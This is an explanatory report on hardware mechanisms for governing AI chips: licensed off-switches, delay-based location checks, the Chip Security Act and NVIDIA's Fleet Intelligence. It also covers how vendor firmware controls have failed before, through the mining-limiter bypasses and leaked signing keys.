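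Even a correct engineering estimate would have assumed that the vendor was willing to add licensing. Petrie hoped that NVIDIA and its competitors would do so in return for permission to sell to customers barred by export controls. But a vendor that does not want that deal has little reason to write the code well. Petrie recommended that auditors and researchers independent of the vendor test the code. He also suggested paying outsiders for each flaw they report, at the vendor's expense if the law allows.

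### What the vendor and the regulator each have to get right

| What has to be true | Responsible | If it is false |
|---|---|---|
| The licensing code contains no way around the meter or the halt | Vendor | Owners run their chips without licences |
| Nobody steals or misuses the key that signs firmware | Vendor | Firmware without the licensing code passes secure boot |
| No signed release that the version counter permits has a serious flaw | Vendor | Owners can keep using that release |
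| The firmware contains the right regulator's public key | Vendor | Somebody else's licences work, and the regulator's may not |
| Each chip has its own ID, which is hard to change | Vendor | One licence runs many chips |
| Nobody steals the key that signs licences | Regulator | The thief can issue unlimited licences |
| Licences go only to approved owners who still have their chips | Regulator | Smuggled chips run on valid licences |
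| Licences arrive on time | Regulator, and the vendor if it distributes them | Honest owners' chips stop |

Petrie wanted someone other than the vendor to decide who gets a licence, since a chip company might approve a doubtful customer to avoid the bad publicity of a refusal. In his design the vendor would at most pass licences on to owners. However, the firmware contains the regulator's public key, and the vendor signs the firmware, so the vendor could replace that key with its own in the next release and issue working licences itself. This may matter little to an American regulator dealing with an American company, which it can inspect, fine or prosecute. But the regulator would probably be an agency of the vendor's own government, so dividing the duties would give a foreign buyer little protection if the regulator and vendor worked together.

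The third assumption in the table is especially demanding, because the owner of an unlicensed chip needs only one bad release to run it. Licensing does give regulators a new way to press owners to update, since they could refuse further licences to any chip whose version counter was too low. That would work on owners who were slow to update, but not on one who had already found a flaw that lets the chip run without a licence.

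The regulator's tasks are less technical but not easy. Smugglers could apply for licences in the name of a respectable company that claims to have the chips in its data centre. Petrie proposes unannounced inspections, after which the regulator would stop issuing licences for any chips found missing. He also suggests requiring several regulators to sign each licence, so that one stolen key would not be enough to forge a licence.

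### Do attacks on single chips matter?

Petrie accepts that skilled attackers with physical access could probably defeat his firmware design on some chips. He argues that designers should worry most about attacks that can be repeated cheaply on thousands of chips, a point he credits to the RAND report by Gabriel Kulp, Lennart Heim and others. Training a frontier model takes thousands of accelerators, so an attack that needs expensive equipment and hours of delicate work on each one would be a poor way to assemble a cluster.

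Suppose a physical attack costs $5,000 per chip and ruins half the chips it is tried on (both numbers are invented). An attacker who wants 10,000 working chips then has to buy 20,000. At $30,000 each, the price that Baker and colleagues used for an H100, the chips cost $600 million, and the attacks cost another $100 million. The total of $700 million is more than twice the $300 million that 10,000 chips would normally cost. That would discourage most companies and criminal groups, but perhaps not a government that considers AI a matter of national security. The main adversary in Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) is a secret project with a budget of $1 billion, which could afford the attack.

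The argument also applies only to physical attacks. A firmware flaw takes a lot of effort to find but almost none to use on the next chip, and the same is true of a stolen signing key. If attacks that scale to many chips matter most, most of the danger lies in the firmware and the keys, and the vendor is responsible for the firmware and one of the two signing keys. Physical work on one chip can also lead to an attack that scales, for example if it reveals a secret that many chips share or a bug that nobody could see from outside.

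The scalability argument depends on how many chips a dangerous project needs. Petrie's 2025 design is meant to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, which suits large training runs. Someone who has stolen a finished model needs far fewer chips to run it, and could spend weeks unlocking each one. The argument is therefore fairly good for slowing down a smuggler who wants to train a frontier model, but much weaker for a hostile state or a thief with a finished model. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes robust protection against tampering, potentially even by states, as essential. That is more than Petrie's firmware design could offer, and the paper lists it among the problems that still need research.

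### An off-switch in the circuits

In his 2025 paper, Petrie proposes moving the licence check out of firmware and into thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, spread across the chip. Each block controls a minor but necessary operation, such as part of an addition or the routing of data. Without a licence, a block stops performing its operation and the chip produces wrong results. To use a stolen chip, an attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the logic beside them.

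Each block works independently:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's allowance is zero.
2. The block generates a random nonce and sends it out, probably through the chip's owner, to whoever authorises its use.
3. The authoriser signs a licence that works only for that nonce.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuitry, then raises its allowance.
5. The allowance falls by one with each operation, and at zero the block stops.

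No fuses are necessary, because a block that uses a new nonce every time does not have to remember old licences. Repeats are too rare to matter. If a million chips with a thousand blocks each received two licences per block per day for five years, they would use about 3.7 trillion licences. The chance that the next 128-bit nonce matched one of them would be about 1 in 10^26. (Petrie's figure is ten times higher, apparently because of a slip in the multiplication.)

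The blocks would also be small. Petrie estimates that each would need 40,000 transistors, mostly for checking signatures. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million transistors, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion in an H100.

This design mostly avoids relying on firmware for security. One of the chip's small control processors could collect the nonces and deliver the licences, but Petrie treats everything outside the blocks as untrusted. Faulty or malicious firmware could stop the chip by failing to pass on these messages, but it could not produce a valid licence. An attacker could not unlock the chip by installing an old signed release or stealing the firmware-signing key, and the vendor could not replace the authoriser's key through an update.

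The vendor would still design the blocks and could leave a way around them. Petrie proposes auditing the design, including checking that every data path passes through several blocks, and then taking apart a random sample of finished chips to see whether they match the design. Inspecting circuits this way is hard, but they stay the same after the sale, whereas firmware can change with every update.

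Thousands of copies of one circuit protect well against damage to individual copies, but if the circuit has a logical flaw, every copy has it. Petrie would therefore mix several designs on the same chip. One design replaces the random numbers with a counter in permanent memory, and would need about 2,000 bits per block for daily licences over five years. That is far more than the number of spare fuses he hoped to find on existing chips, but designers of a new chip could make room for that many.

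Another variant uses no cryptography. Each block shares 10,000 secret bits with the authoriser, and each monthly licence reveals 50 of them. After 100 licences, including some spares for restarts, an eavesdropper might know half the secret and would have to guess about 25 of the 50 bits in the next licence. That takes around 2^25 attempts. If the block enforces a one-second delay per attempt, the guessing takes about a year and gains the attacker one licence for one block out of thousands.

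### What the hardware version costs

An off-switch built into a chip's circuits can't be added to chips that already exist. Petrie guessed in 2024 that a hardware version would take two to four years. In his 2025 paper, he wrote only that new hardware usually takes years to design and manufacture, and that the new chips then take even longer to displace the old ones. The off-switch circuits would also complicate the chip's layout, and a mistake in them could stop honest owners from using the chip, which a firmware update couldn't fix.

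The authorisation keys become more dangerous too. Anyone who steals them can license any chip that accepts them, and the owners cannot install a replacement key because the old one is part of the silicon. If someone destroys every copy, all those chips stop permanently. Petrie suggests keeping backups in several countries or regions, requiring several parties to cooperate to use a key, and using different keys for different batches of chips. He would also make licences last for days, so that a broken connection would not immediately stop a data centre.

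Every exchange also sends about 10 kilobytes out of each chip, or 100 megabytes from a cluster of 10,000. That is not much data, but it could hide secrets, because nonces are random numbers and an outsider can't tell random numbers from encrypted data. The owner of an isolated cluster would need some assurance that the blocks were not leaking its data, and would probably want to inspect the design as closely as the regulator did.

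Whoever controls the keys could also deliberately abuse them, stopping every chip that depends on them within days without breaking into anything. A government could do this to a smuggler, but also to an ally in a trade dispute. A more reliable off-switch could do more damage when used this way, and the embedded version is designed to be very reliable.

NVIDIA has publicly opposed kill switches in chips, arguing that they "create single points of failure". It cites the Clipper Chip, an American encryption chip of 1993 that gave the government a way to read users' messages and turned out to have serious flaws. NVIDIA has a commercial interest, and the comparison is inexact because a licence would let the government control whether a chip runs without giving it access to users' secrets. A licensing function also need not be hidden from buyers. But the objection about single points of failure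 is a good one. In the firmware version, a flaw in one piece of code could unlock every chip that runs it. The embedded version replaces that code with thousands of circuits, but all the chips still depend on a small set of keys. Requiring several parties to use the keys together would reduce this risk without removing it.

### Foster's plan for a law

The main legislative push for licensing comes from Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois and former particle physicist who has designed computer chips. In May 2025, Reuters reported that he was planning a bill that would require a way to track chips after their sale and prevent them from starting without a proper export licence.

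Only the first part made quick progress. Later that month, eight members of the House introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require vendors to include technology that verifies where their chips are, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The act, which Foster cosponsors, would not let anyone disable a chip found in the wrong country.

Foster returned to the second part in a November 2026 interview with MIT Technology Review, saying he would introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced processors. Two accounts of the interview describe the check differently. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that each processor would have to verify its licence before connecting, while ynet's *מה אנבידיה לא מספרת?* reports that a chip would need an active licence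 to run at all. The difference could matter a great deal, because if chips checked their licences only when they went online, a smuggler could avoid the check by keeping a cluster off outside networks.

Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's representatives privately told Foster the company could carry out the Chip Security Act's tracking measures. They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond when asked to confirm the statement. The reported statement was about tracking location, so it is little evidence of whether NVIDIA thinks it could build a secure licensing system or would be willing to.

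Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. Congress had not yet passed the defence bill, though it has passed one every year for half a century. Foster's licensing bill was not among the three, and he did not plan to introduce it until the following year. Neither Infobae nor ynet mentions whether his bill would cover chips already in use or only future ones. Chips already in use would need something like Petrie's firmware update, while designers could build the check into the circuits of future chips.

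## How far do checks on a chip's location rely on its vendor?

A licensing scheme can cut off a smuggled chip only after the regulator learns that it was smuggled. To help regulators find out, the Chip Security Act requires some way to check where exported chips are. The leading alternative to GPS is to time how long a chip takes to answer a message. GPS is unsuitable because its signals are easy to fake and too weak to get through the walls of a data centre, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains.

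### A reply in 12 milliseconds

Suppose a vendor has exported a chip to Malaysia, and a regulator wants to know whether it is still there. The regulator sets up a "landmark", a trusted server at a known location, in Kuala Lumpur. The check has three steps:

1. The landmark sends the chip a nonce and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the nonce with its private key, much as it does in remote attestation, and sends the signature back.
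3. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature.

No signal travels faster than light, so the time on the clock limits how far away the chip can be:

`maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2`

If a landmark in Kuala Lumpur receives the chip's reply 12 milliseconds after sending a message, the signal spent at most 6 milliseconds travelling each way. Light covers about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, which puts the chip within about 1,200 km of the landmark. In a vacuum it covers 300 km per millisecond, which raises the limit to 1,800 km. A careful regulator would use the larger limit, because a smuggler might send the messages by radio, which is faster than fibre. Even then, the chip can't be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,500 km from Kuala Lumpur, because a round trip would take almost 17 milliseconds at the speed of light in a vacuum.

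A reply after 40 milliseconds would prove very little, because the chip could be in China or right beside the landmark on a congested network. The landmark can repeat the test and keep the fastest result, since congestion can only slow a reply. The owner can also add delay, but this only makes the chip look farther away. Routing the messages through an accomplice in Kuala Lumpur wouldn't help either, because the accomplice would still have to wait for the chip's signature.

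All this assumes that the private key stays inside the chip. If a smuggler extracts the key, a laptop in Kuala Lumpur can sign on behalf of a chip in Shenzhen and reply almost at once.

Signing also takes time, and every millisecond of it that the landmark does not subtract adds 100 km to the limit in fibre, or 150 km in a vacuum. The landmark can safely subtract only the shortest time in which the chip could sign. If it subtracted a typical time instead, a chip that signed unusually fast would look nearer than it was. The vendor is best placed to know the shortest signing time.

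The method works less well near a border. Hanoi is roughly 140 km from China, so a single landmark there would need a reply in less than a millisecond, including the time taken to sign it, to rule China out. Using several landmarks can narrow the area. Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy page in favour of the bill, gives a precision of about 50 miles. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, puts it at about 20 miles at best, according to a Tech Times report cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Either precision is enough to distinguish Malaysia from mainland China, but not two data centres in the same city.

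### What the vendor could falsify

Measuring a chip's distance need not depend on the vendor, because the measurement relies on the speed of light and a regulator could run its own landmarks. But the chip's identity still depends on the vendor's certificate, as it does in remote attestation. If the vendor certified a key that wasn't in any chip, a customer with that key could sign replies from anywhere. The customer could do the same with a real chip's key if signed firmware leaked it.

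A location check therefore protects much better against the owner than against the vendor. NVIDIA earns the same from a chip wherever it ends up, so it has some reason to be lax about preventing diversion. As with licensing, the threat of prosecution should reassure an American regulator much more than a foreign government.

An outside attacker who can't forge a signature can still slow down the network, which would make an honest owner's chips appear farther away, perhaps outside the permitted country. So a regulator should treat a slow reply as a reason to check again, not as proof of smuggling.

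### Fleet Intelligence

NVIDIA's own chip-tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence, began as an optional product for data-centre operators. Before its release, an NVIDIA official said the location feature would estimate a chip's position from communication delays with servers that NVIDIA runs, and would rely on the GPU's confidential-computing functions, TRT World reported. NVIDIA presented the product in December 2025. According to Infobae, the company confirmed to Reuters that the tool could show which country a chip was in, but did not say whether it would work against smuggling.

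Customers install a program called an agent, which runs on the server's operating system and not on the GPU. It collects readings such as temperature, power use and errors, and sends them to NVIDIA's cloud service. NVIDIA describes the agent as read-only and has published its source code so that customers can see what it collects. The published code does not cover all the software the agent needs, since NVIDIA's *RPM Installation* lists a proprietary version of the company's GPU management software among the required packages.

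Firmware matters for the tool's second function, attestation. Once a day, or whenever the customer asks, the agent collects the GPU's signed report and sends it to NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service for checking.

Fleet Intelligence can monitor Hopper GPUs such as the H100, but it supports attestation only on the two later generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Its information about an H100 therefore comes from software on a machine that the owner controls, and a dishonest owner could presumably change that software or feed it false readings. This seems to be a limit of the product rather than the chip, because H100s can sign attestation reports, and Transformer mentions a successful demonstration of delay-based checks on them.

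NVIDIA's cloud service receives the data first. Customers see the results on a dashboard and can download reports that list each GPU with its integrity status. A government auditor that relied on such a report would depend on NVIDIA to judge evidence from its own chips. The auditor would be more independent if it could send its own nonces and time the replies using its own landmarks.

It is also unclear how the released tool establishes location. NVIDIA's introduction to the product does not mention measuring message delays. It describes "compute zones", groups of machines that customers enrol in the same physical or cloud location, but a zone might be only a label the customer chose. NVIDIA may well use delays too, as its official said it would, but an auditor would need to know which kind of evidence supports the country named in a report.

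### NVIDIA makes the tool compulsory for some customers

On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA said it would require non-US "neoclouds", cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI computing, to use Fleet Intelligence. Its stated aim is to help combat "possible smuggling and diversion" (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). According to IANS, the neoclouds will use the tool to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls. NVIDIA also said it would check customers' sites after delivery, CBS News reports in *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

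NVIDIA said Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Voltgrid News points out that nobody outside the company has checked this number, and that the share of GPUs covered can't be calculated without a total for all those in use. For comparison, *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. If that estimate is about right, Fleet Intelligence covers fewer than a quarter as many chips as smugglers moved in those two years.

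NVIDIA's announcement left out the start date, the chip models and what happens to a company that refuses. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* found no enforcement procedures or penalties either. The list of models will matter a lot, because a requirement that covers Hopper chips without attestation would be fairly easy to cheat.

NVIDIA can enforce the rule by refusing to sell to customers who break it. This should work on an established neocloud that wants the next generation of GPUs. It would work less well on the kind of smuggler that Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), described to Transformer: a shell company that imports chips legally into a country such as Malaysia, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears.

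### What the Chip Security Act asks for

NVIDIA's requirement is a company policy, which NVIDIA can change. The Chip Security Act would create a legal duty covering the most advanced AI chips, those in export-control categories 3A090 and 4A090, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. The bill's wording has changed several times since Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Senate version in May 2025.

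The Act does not require a location check in firmware. A July 2025 draft published by the House Rules Committee defines a "chip security mechanism" as a physical mechanism or one that works through software, firmware or hardware. Its examples include regular audits at the customer's site and "ping-based location verification", the usual name in Washington for delay-based checks. Regular certification by an American company that keeps secure control of the chips also counts.

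Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. It keeps the broad definition, and as Rehman reads it, one mechanism is enough and the Commerce Department chooses which. She has no legal training, as she says herself, but her comparison of the deadlines is straightforward:

| Requirement | May 2025 bill | March 2026 committee text |
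|---|---|---|
| Exported chips must have a security mechanism | Within 180 days of enactment | Within one year |
| Rule on reporting suspected diversion or tampering | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| Assessment of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years |
| Stronger mechanisms, if the assessment favours them | Commerce "shall" require them | Commerce "may" require them, within two years of the assessment |

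So under the March text, the stronger mechanisms could arrive as late as four years after enactment, or not at all. Rehman also objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, so an owner could prepare for them. This criticism seems fair, and it applies most to the mechanism that relies least on the vendor.

The March text requires reliable verification only "to the maximum extent practicable", using techniques that are feasible on the day the Act becomes law. A vendor could argue that it therefore need not use any technique it has not yet built. But it would be hard to call a delay-based tool infeasible when NVIDIA already sells it or gives it away.

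Opponents have often said that the Act would mandate kill switches. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that the Act "explicitly forbids" them, but the clause it quotes from a 2025 text only bars reading the Act as *requiring* a mechanism that hinders how a chip works, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area.) The clause would not prevent a vendor from adding a kill switch voluntarily, or Congress from requiring one in another law, such as the licensing bill that Foster plans.

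In early December 2026, the Act still depended on Congress passing the annual defence bill. People familiar with the talks told Eastland that the three chip bills attached to it had changed very little. According to her summary, the Commerce Department would have to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring. Congressional leaders had not yet released the final text, so it was unclear whether it would keep the March deadlines or the clause on kill switches. If Congress enacts those deadlines in December, exported chips will need a mechanism by December 2027.

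### Untested, or already working?

In July 2025, trade groups including the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, asked the House for a "comprehensive technical feasibility and standardization review process" before any legislation. In March 2026 the association opposed the Act again, saying its requirements were new, untested and potentially infeasible, according to Infobae.

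NVIDIA seems to have taken a different position in private, if Foster's account of his talks with the company is right. Nobody has confirmed his account, but it fits with other evidence. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes an earlier NVIDIA statement that location verification software was "technically feasible to develop", and NVIDIA has since required some customers to use such software.

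The two sides may partly be discussing different cases. NVIDIA can almost certainly find out roughly where a recent GPU is if its owner cooperates and connects it to the internet. A check that works against a smuggler with money and engineers is much harder to build. Tech Times, as cited by Voltgrid News, warned that well-resourced adversaries could make a chip appear to be somewhere permitted. Nobody has published a test of Fleet Intelligence against an owner who was trying to fake a chip's location, and its use by willing customers on 100,000 GPUs does not show how well it would resist one.

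Avellar (2026) argues in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that a mechanism that can be beaten is still useful if it makes evasion more expensive. As with physical attacks on licensing, a smuggler would have to extract the key from each chip separately, unless a firmware flaw exposed all the keys.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* raises another objection, that a location function gives attackers one more thing to break into. Supporters answer that the function would reuse attestation, which the chips already have, and that the owner would control the software. They are probably right that a small, open-source program adds little risk to the chip itself. But an owner would still have to install it on every server and let it communicate with outside systems, which some operators of sensitive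 clusters will refuse to do. Mark Dalton, in R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026), complains that passing the Act as part of the defence bill has cut short the debate about such questions.

### What the checks would cost

Cost estimates are low but differ. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that a delay-based system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Transformer gives another IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million annually. The highest figure is about the price of 400 H100s. The demonstration on H100s used ordinary Google cloud servers as landmarks, so a regulator might not need to buy new ones.

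*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of CSET, compared the methods and concluded that ping-based checks were the cheapest, according to Infobae, which cites MIT Technology Review. Infobae adds that the magazine itself considers these checks the hardest to evade. That is more doubtful than the claim about cost, at least if a smuggler can extract keys. An inspector who counts the chips in a building does not have to trust a signature, although an owner can fool an inspector in other ways.

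Avellar reaches a similar conclusion about cost. On-site inspections work but take so much labour that she would keep them for high-risk exports. Video inspections are cheaper, but an owner could stage them or generate the footage with AI. She would use delay-based checks first, then send inspectors or ask for a video if a result looked wrong.

The government's costs would be modest. Congress's budget office (CBO, 2026) estimated that the Act would create work for 10 more full-time employees at the Bureau of Industry and Security, at a total cost of $12 million from 2026 to 2031. They would write rules, process licence applications, find unlicensed exporters and report to Congress. The estimate excludes what vendors and owners would spend on the mechanisms. Ten people could not inspect many data centres, so the bureau would depend heavily on reports from companies.

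### Missing chips and rented chips

A fast, correctly signed reply is good evidence that a particular chip was within a certain distance of the landmark at that moment. But a smuggler has no reason to let a chip in Shenzhen reply. Diverted chips would mostly fail to reply, and chips also fail to reply for many innocent reasons, such as breaking down, waiting in a warehouse or sitting in a cluster that is deliberately cut off from outside networks.

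Suppose a regulator tracks a million exported chips, and on an average day 1 per cent of them fail to reply for innocent reasons (both numbers are invented). It would have 10,000 silent chips to explain every day. Grunewald told Transformer that a large smuggled shipment can contain about 10,000 GPUs, which would double that number if they all went silent on the same day. The regulator would notice that, but perhaps not if the smugglers took the chips offline gradually over a year. It would do better to look for chips that stay silent for weeks, or for one owner whose chips are silent unusually often.

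To notice a missing chip, the regulator also has to know that the chip exists and who is supposed to have it. The March text would let the Commerce Department keep a record of the location and end user of every exported advanced chip, but according to Rehman it would not require the department to do so. The obvious source for such a list would be the vendor, which knows which chips it has made and sold, so the regulator would rely on the vendor for this too. The regulator could partly check the list against customs and shipping records.

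Delay-based checks are weakest between the factory and the data centre. Avellar notes that they reveal little while chips are being shipped or stored, and Transformer reports that smuggling typically happens in transit. A chip that never reaches its declared destination doesn't send a first reply, so the regulator would need to set a deadline for every exported chip to report, and smuggled chips could already be running in China by the time it passed.

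A Chinese company can also use restricted chips without smuggling them, by renting them from a data centre abroad. Every chip will then pass its location check, since none has moved. The Commerce Department announced a rule on such remote access on 16 November 2026, and NVIDIA says it will apply the rule worldwide. Enforcing the rule requires finding out who the cloud company's customers are. Avellar treats a chip's location, its user's identity and the purpose of its use as separate things to verify, and for the last two she suggests checking company records rather than chips.

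The signed reply doesn't show what the chip is computing. An H100 signs the nonce in the same way whether it is training a forbidden model or predicting the weather. Supporters of location checks present this as an advantage, because customers would not have to expose their work. In AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, a supporter named Burga says that the check would reveal nothing about what is happening inside the chip. A location check may be enough for an export control that bars certain countries from having the chips. It would be much less useful for a treaty that limited the training of large models, where it would mainly help confirm that each side's declared chips were where that side said they were.

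At least one version of the Act seems to have gone beyond checking location. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, complained in DQ India's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* that the bill's latest text raised the possibility of "workload verification methods". A landmark server could not verify workloads, however precisely it timed the chip's replies. That would require something like the workload certificates that Baker and colleagues proposed, and the regulator would then have to trust the vendor's code to report accurately on everything the chip did.

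## How has vendor control over firmware failed?

Licences, location checks and attestation all depend on the vendor to write sound code, keep its signing keys secret and fix its mistakes. Vendors have failed at all three. The closest precedent for a governance restriction is a limit that NVIDIA placed on some of its gaming cards in 2021, because owners could make money by defeating it.

### NVIDIA's mining limiter

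In early 2021, miners of the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying up gaming GPUs. Mining meant computing enormous numbers of hashes, and a card earned money in proportion to its hash rate. NVIDIA announced in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021) that the driver for a new card, the RTX 3060, would detect Ethereum mining and cut the hash rate by about 50 per cent. It also launched a separate line of cards for miners.

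The company told journalists that the limiter was "not just a driver thing". According to Legit Reviews' *Mistake Enables Full GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining*, the limiter required a secure handshake between the driver, the chip and the card's start-up firmware. Signature checks were supposed to stop miners from substituting their own driver.

About two weeks after the RTX 3060 went on sale, NVIDIA itself released a driver that lifted most of the card's restriction on cryptocurrency mining. Version 470.05, intended for developers and people testing Windows, lacked part of the limiter. NVIDIA withdrew the driver and said it had "inadvertently included code used for internal development", according to *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* (Smith, 2021). But copies were already circulating, and the cards kept accepting them because the signature was genuine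 and the driver had no expiry date. The damage was limited because a few other mining checks still worked and the driver ran only on Windows, while large mining operations preferred Linux.

The signature check correctly confirmed that NVIDIA had approved the driver. Chip licensing may well be simpler than the mining limiter, as Petrie expected, but it would be open to the same kind of mistake. Engineers working on licensing firmware would presumably also keep internal versions with the licence check switched off. If the vendor signed one and it leaked, it would unlock every chip whose version counter allowed it to run.

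NVIDIA took about two months to repair its Ethereum mining limiter, and the repair applied only to new cards. Miners with older cards had a strong incentive not to update their firmware. *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080, 3070, & 3060* (Smith, 2021) describes revised start-up firmware that rejects any driver below a minimum version, which blocks drivers without the limiter. Revised RTX 3060s, apparently with the same protection, began shipping in mid-May 2021. According to Wuebbling's *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*, NVIDIA extended the limiter to three more models at about the same time, but not to cards that customers had already bought.

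The revised limiter held for about three months. In August 2021 NiceHash, a company that makes mining software, got restricted cards up to 70 per cent of their full hash rate. In May 2022 it reached 100 per cent on most models, which outside testers confirmed, according to TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards*. Later that month NVIDIA released a driver that halved the rate again. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Latest Driver Update Tackles Cryptomining Crack* predicted that committed miners would stay on the previous driver. A machine used only for mining did not need the new drivers that gamers needed for new games.

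The money at stake was modest by the standards of AI. Smith estimated that an unrestricted RTX 3060 could earn about $5 a day in profit. If the limiter cost the owner half of that, a miner with 1,000 cards could have gained roughly $900,000 a year by defeating it. Someone with 10,000 H100s has spent about $300 million on chips and would have much more to gain from defeating a restriction on them.

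NVIDIA removed the limiter because it no longer had a purpose. On 15 September 2022 Ethereum switched to a system that does not need GPUs, and about a month later NVIDIA released a driver without the limit. PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) describes a test on a related currency, in which an RTX 3080 Ti went from 75 million hashes per second to over 103 million. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) reports that NVIDIA did not mention the change in the driver's release notes. The omission did no harm in this case, but a vendor could drop a governance function from an ordinary update in the same way. Remote attestation would show the verifier that the chip had loaded a new version, but not that the function was gone.

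NVIDIA also had good commercial reasons to want the limiter to work. Smith notes that NVIDIA's mining cards sold at higher prices, and that keeping miners away from gaming cards would prevent a glut of second-hand gaming cards when the mining boom ended. A governance function would mainly benefit others, so the company would have less reason to maintain it well.

### The 2022 theft

On 23 February 2022 NVIDIA discovered an intrusion into its systems. The company confirmed that the intruder had taken employee credentials and some proprietary information and had begun publishing them, according to TechTarget's *Nvidia confirms breach proprietary data leaked online* (2022). It did not say how much had been taken. Have I Been Pwned's *NVIDIA Data Breach*, an entry in a public register of stolen passwords, lists more than 70,000 employee email addresses and password hashes. Arghire's *Credentials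 of 71,000 NVIDIA Employees Leaked Following Cyberattack* reports that the thieves cracked many of the hashes and made them available to other hackers.

A gang called Lapsus$ claimed responsibility for the theft, and most of the more alarming details come from the gang itself. It said it had a terabyte of data, including schematics and driver and firmware code, and that it was selling a way around the mining limiter (HotHardware's *Hackers Threaten NVIDIA With 1TB Data Leak* reproduces the announcement). By early March it had published only about 20 gigabytes. Sims, in *Nvidia attackers threaten to leak mining-limiter bypass algorithm*, treated the bypass as unproven and noted that another supposed unlocker had turned out to be malware a week earlier. NiceHash's full unlock came about two months after the theft, but no published evidence connects the two.

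The published files contained two of NVIDIA's code-signing certificates and the means to sign with them. Both had expired, one in 2014 and the other in 2018, but Windows still accepted them for drivers, as HotHardware's *Oh Great, Hackers Are Using Stolen NVIDIA Certificates To Sign Windows Malware* explains. ITPro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection* reports that within days researchers found malware signed with them. These certificates vouch for Windows software, and there is no sign that the gang got the keys that sign GPU firmware. The theft of those keys would have been much more serious for governance.

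Lapsus$ also demanded that NVIDIA issue a firmware update removing the limiter from all its 30-series cards, threatening to publish NVIDIA's hardware files if it refused. NVIDIA evidently didn't comply, since the limiter stayed until October. Still, the demand shows how an attacker without a signing key might try to pressure the company that has it into signing firmware. The vendor's government could apply much more pressure than a criminal gang.

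### Leaked keys and test keys

Other companies have lost keys that do protect firmware. In spring 2023 a ransomware group broke into MSI, a Taiwanese computer maker, demanded $4 million, and published the stolen files when MSI did not pay. Binarly's *Leaked MSI Source Code with Intel OEM Keys* (2023) reports that the files included firmware signing keys for 57 products and Intel Boot Guard keys for 166, though Help Net Security's *MSI’s firmware, Intel Boot Guard private keys leaked* (2023) had earlier put the second figure at 116. Boot Guard, a secure-boot feature, checks the first firmware a PC runs against a key whose hash the manufacturer has burned into fuses. Binarly sells tools for detecting such problems and benefits from the publicity, but other researchers have since used the leaked keys to make an MSI machine accept altered firmware.

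An attacker who has these keys needs only administrator rights on the computer, according to Binarly's *Dissecting Intel's Explanation of Key Usage in Integrated Firmware Images (IFWI)* (2023). MSI responded by telling customers to download firmware only from its official website. This advice is sensible for owners who want to keep attackers out, but it doesn't stop an owner who wants to run altered firmware, which is the case that matters most for governance.

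Binarly examined the firmware on MSI's website and found no sign that the intruders had planted anything in it. However, it expects vulnerable machines to remain in use for years, because withdrawing a leaked key can take years and is sometimes impossible by design. Fuses are a good place to keep a reference to the vendor's key as long as the key stays secret, because they are permanent and an owner can't replace the reference. If the key leaks, the vendor can't replace the reference either.

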